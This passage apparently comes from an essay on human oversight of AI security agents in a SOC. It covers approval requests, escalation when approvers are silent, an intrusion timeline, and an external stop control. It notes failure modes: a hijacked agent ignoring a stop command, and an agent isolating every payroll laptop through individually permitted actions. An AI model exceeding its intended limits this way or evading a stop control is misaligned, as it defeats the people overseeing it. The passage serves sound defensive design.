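Missing logs are on the list because an agent may treat a lack of logs as a sign that nothing is wrong. Rowe's *AI in the SOC* reports the view of Dan Petrillo, of the security firm BlueVoyant, that automated systems can't resolve such failures alone. His example is a firewall update that breaks the software reading the firewall's logs. The agent can also fail, so separate software should call a person if the agent stops responding. Malik's system does this when any of its agents misses a time limit.

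The approver needs enough information to disagree. Ghanem lists this information as the evidence, its source, how uncertain the machine's assessment is, and which limits apply. The request should also state what the agent has already done, what the proposed action would interrupt, how to undo it, and when the request expires. *SENTINEL-RL* produces some of this automatically. It tests each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network, attaches a report of the likely effects to the incident record, and writes a script to reverse the measure.

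An approval request that opens with "Shut down payroll?" gives approvers no chance to form their own judgement first. For the few most disruptive actions, the agent could send the evidence, ask what the approver would do, and only then show its proposal. This takes longer, so it is practical only if smaller steps are already slowing the intruder.

If nobody answers, the agent should treat an L2 request as refused, keep its smaller measures in place and call the next person. NIST suggests waiting 15 minutes, which is too long when the average breakout time is 29 minutes and software can phone several people at once. *Autonomy in Check* (2026) describes one way to keep the smaller measures safe. Its agent can choose only from a fixed list of actions, and critical connections are automatically exempt from those that slow traffic or isolate devices.

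Here is the earlier night-time intrusion under the new procedure. The times are again assumptions.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The intruder starts a program on the clerk's laptop |
| 02:02 | The SIEM raises an alert and the agent begins triage |
| 02:05 | The agent isolates the laptop and notifies the incident lead |
| 02:07 | The agent finds that the clerk's account is also signed in to payroll from an unfamiliar address. It disables the account, ends its sessions, and asks the finance director and a deputy whether to take payroll offline |
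| 02:12 | Neither has answered, so the agent phones the executive on call |
| 02:15 | The executive answers and reads the evidence |
| 02:20 | The executive keeps payroll running and asks the lead to examine the server |

The laptop goes offline after 5 minutes instead of 61. A person still takes 13 minutes to decide on payroll, but the intruder no longer has the account.

Any analyst on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, because a few minutes without automatic containment usually do less damage than a runaway error. Restarting it should require the incident lead's approval. The stop control has to work from outside the agent, for example by cancelling its permissions, since an intruder who has taken over the agent could make it ignore a stop command. Ghanem recommends regular drills that measure how long a stop takes.

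The stop control should block new actions but keep isolated machines isolated, because releasing them all after a mistaken stop could let a real intruder back onto the network. An intruder might also steal an analyst's account and use it to switch the agent off, so each stop should immediately alert the lead by phone.

### Objections

Human approval may be too slow even with this procedure. If approval takes 13 minutes, an intruder who reaches a payment server in 27 seconds will get there first. Ghanem proposes that people approve a class of reversible actions beforehand, so that software can carry them out at full speed. He also predicts that, at high volumes, checking a sample of these actions will catch more errors than approving each one, because reviewers who see every action stop paying attention. Nobody has tested this prediction. Ghanem's approach doesn't help with urgent actions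 that are neither reversible nor verifiable. For those, the company has to accept either some losses to intruders or some wrongful shutdowns.

Petrillo, by contrast, would keep people in control of execution, arguing that AI makes mistakes and organisations need someone accountable. His firm sells a service that combines analysts with AI, so he has an interest in that conclusion. His concern about ambiguous cases is reasonable but a weak reason to leave a clearly infected laptop connected while someone looks for an approver.

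Fixed limits may also be too coarse for new attacks, since the list of permitted actions reflects attacks that the people who wrote it had seen or imagined. This matters less for containment than for detection, because even an unfamiliar attack usually has to use some account, machine or connection that the agent can cut off. An attack through a system the agent is not allowed to touch, such as the backup server, is harder to contain. Letting the agent invent its own response would close that gap, but would also give more power to anyone who deceived it. It is safer to have the agent call a person and to revise the list afterwards.

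Reversible actions can add up to serious harm. Suppose the payroll department has 30 laptops and the agent may isolate any of them without approval. If it isolates all 30 on the day of the pay run, nobody gets paid, even though the agent had no permission to shut down payroll. Isolating one of two servers that back each other up may be harmless until the agent isolates the other. Limits on single actions can't prevent this, so the company also needs limits on totals, such as isolating no more than five laptops in one department. Before each repair, Malik's system checks which services depend on the device, whether enough spare capacity remains, and what other work is under way. *SENTINEL-RL*'s simulation checks for similar mistakes, such as cutting off the only working server that translates network names into addresses. Both checks depend on an accurate map of the network, which many SOCs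 lack.

Finally, one approver can become the bottleneck. Slankamenac warns that a company can automate a whole investigation and still have the response waiting for one person. Calling several people helps. If three approvers each have an independent 60% chance of answering within five minutes, the probability that at least one answers is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. At 02:00 the chances are not independent, because all three are probably asleep, so a company that depends on quick approval should pay someone to work overnight. Calling several people also means that whoever answers first makes the decision, and that person may know the least about the system. The company can reduce this risk by naming only approvers who have rehearsed the decision and by requiring approval for only a few actions.
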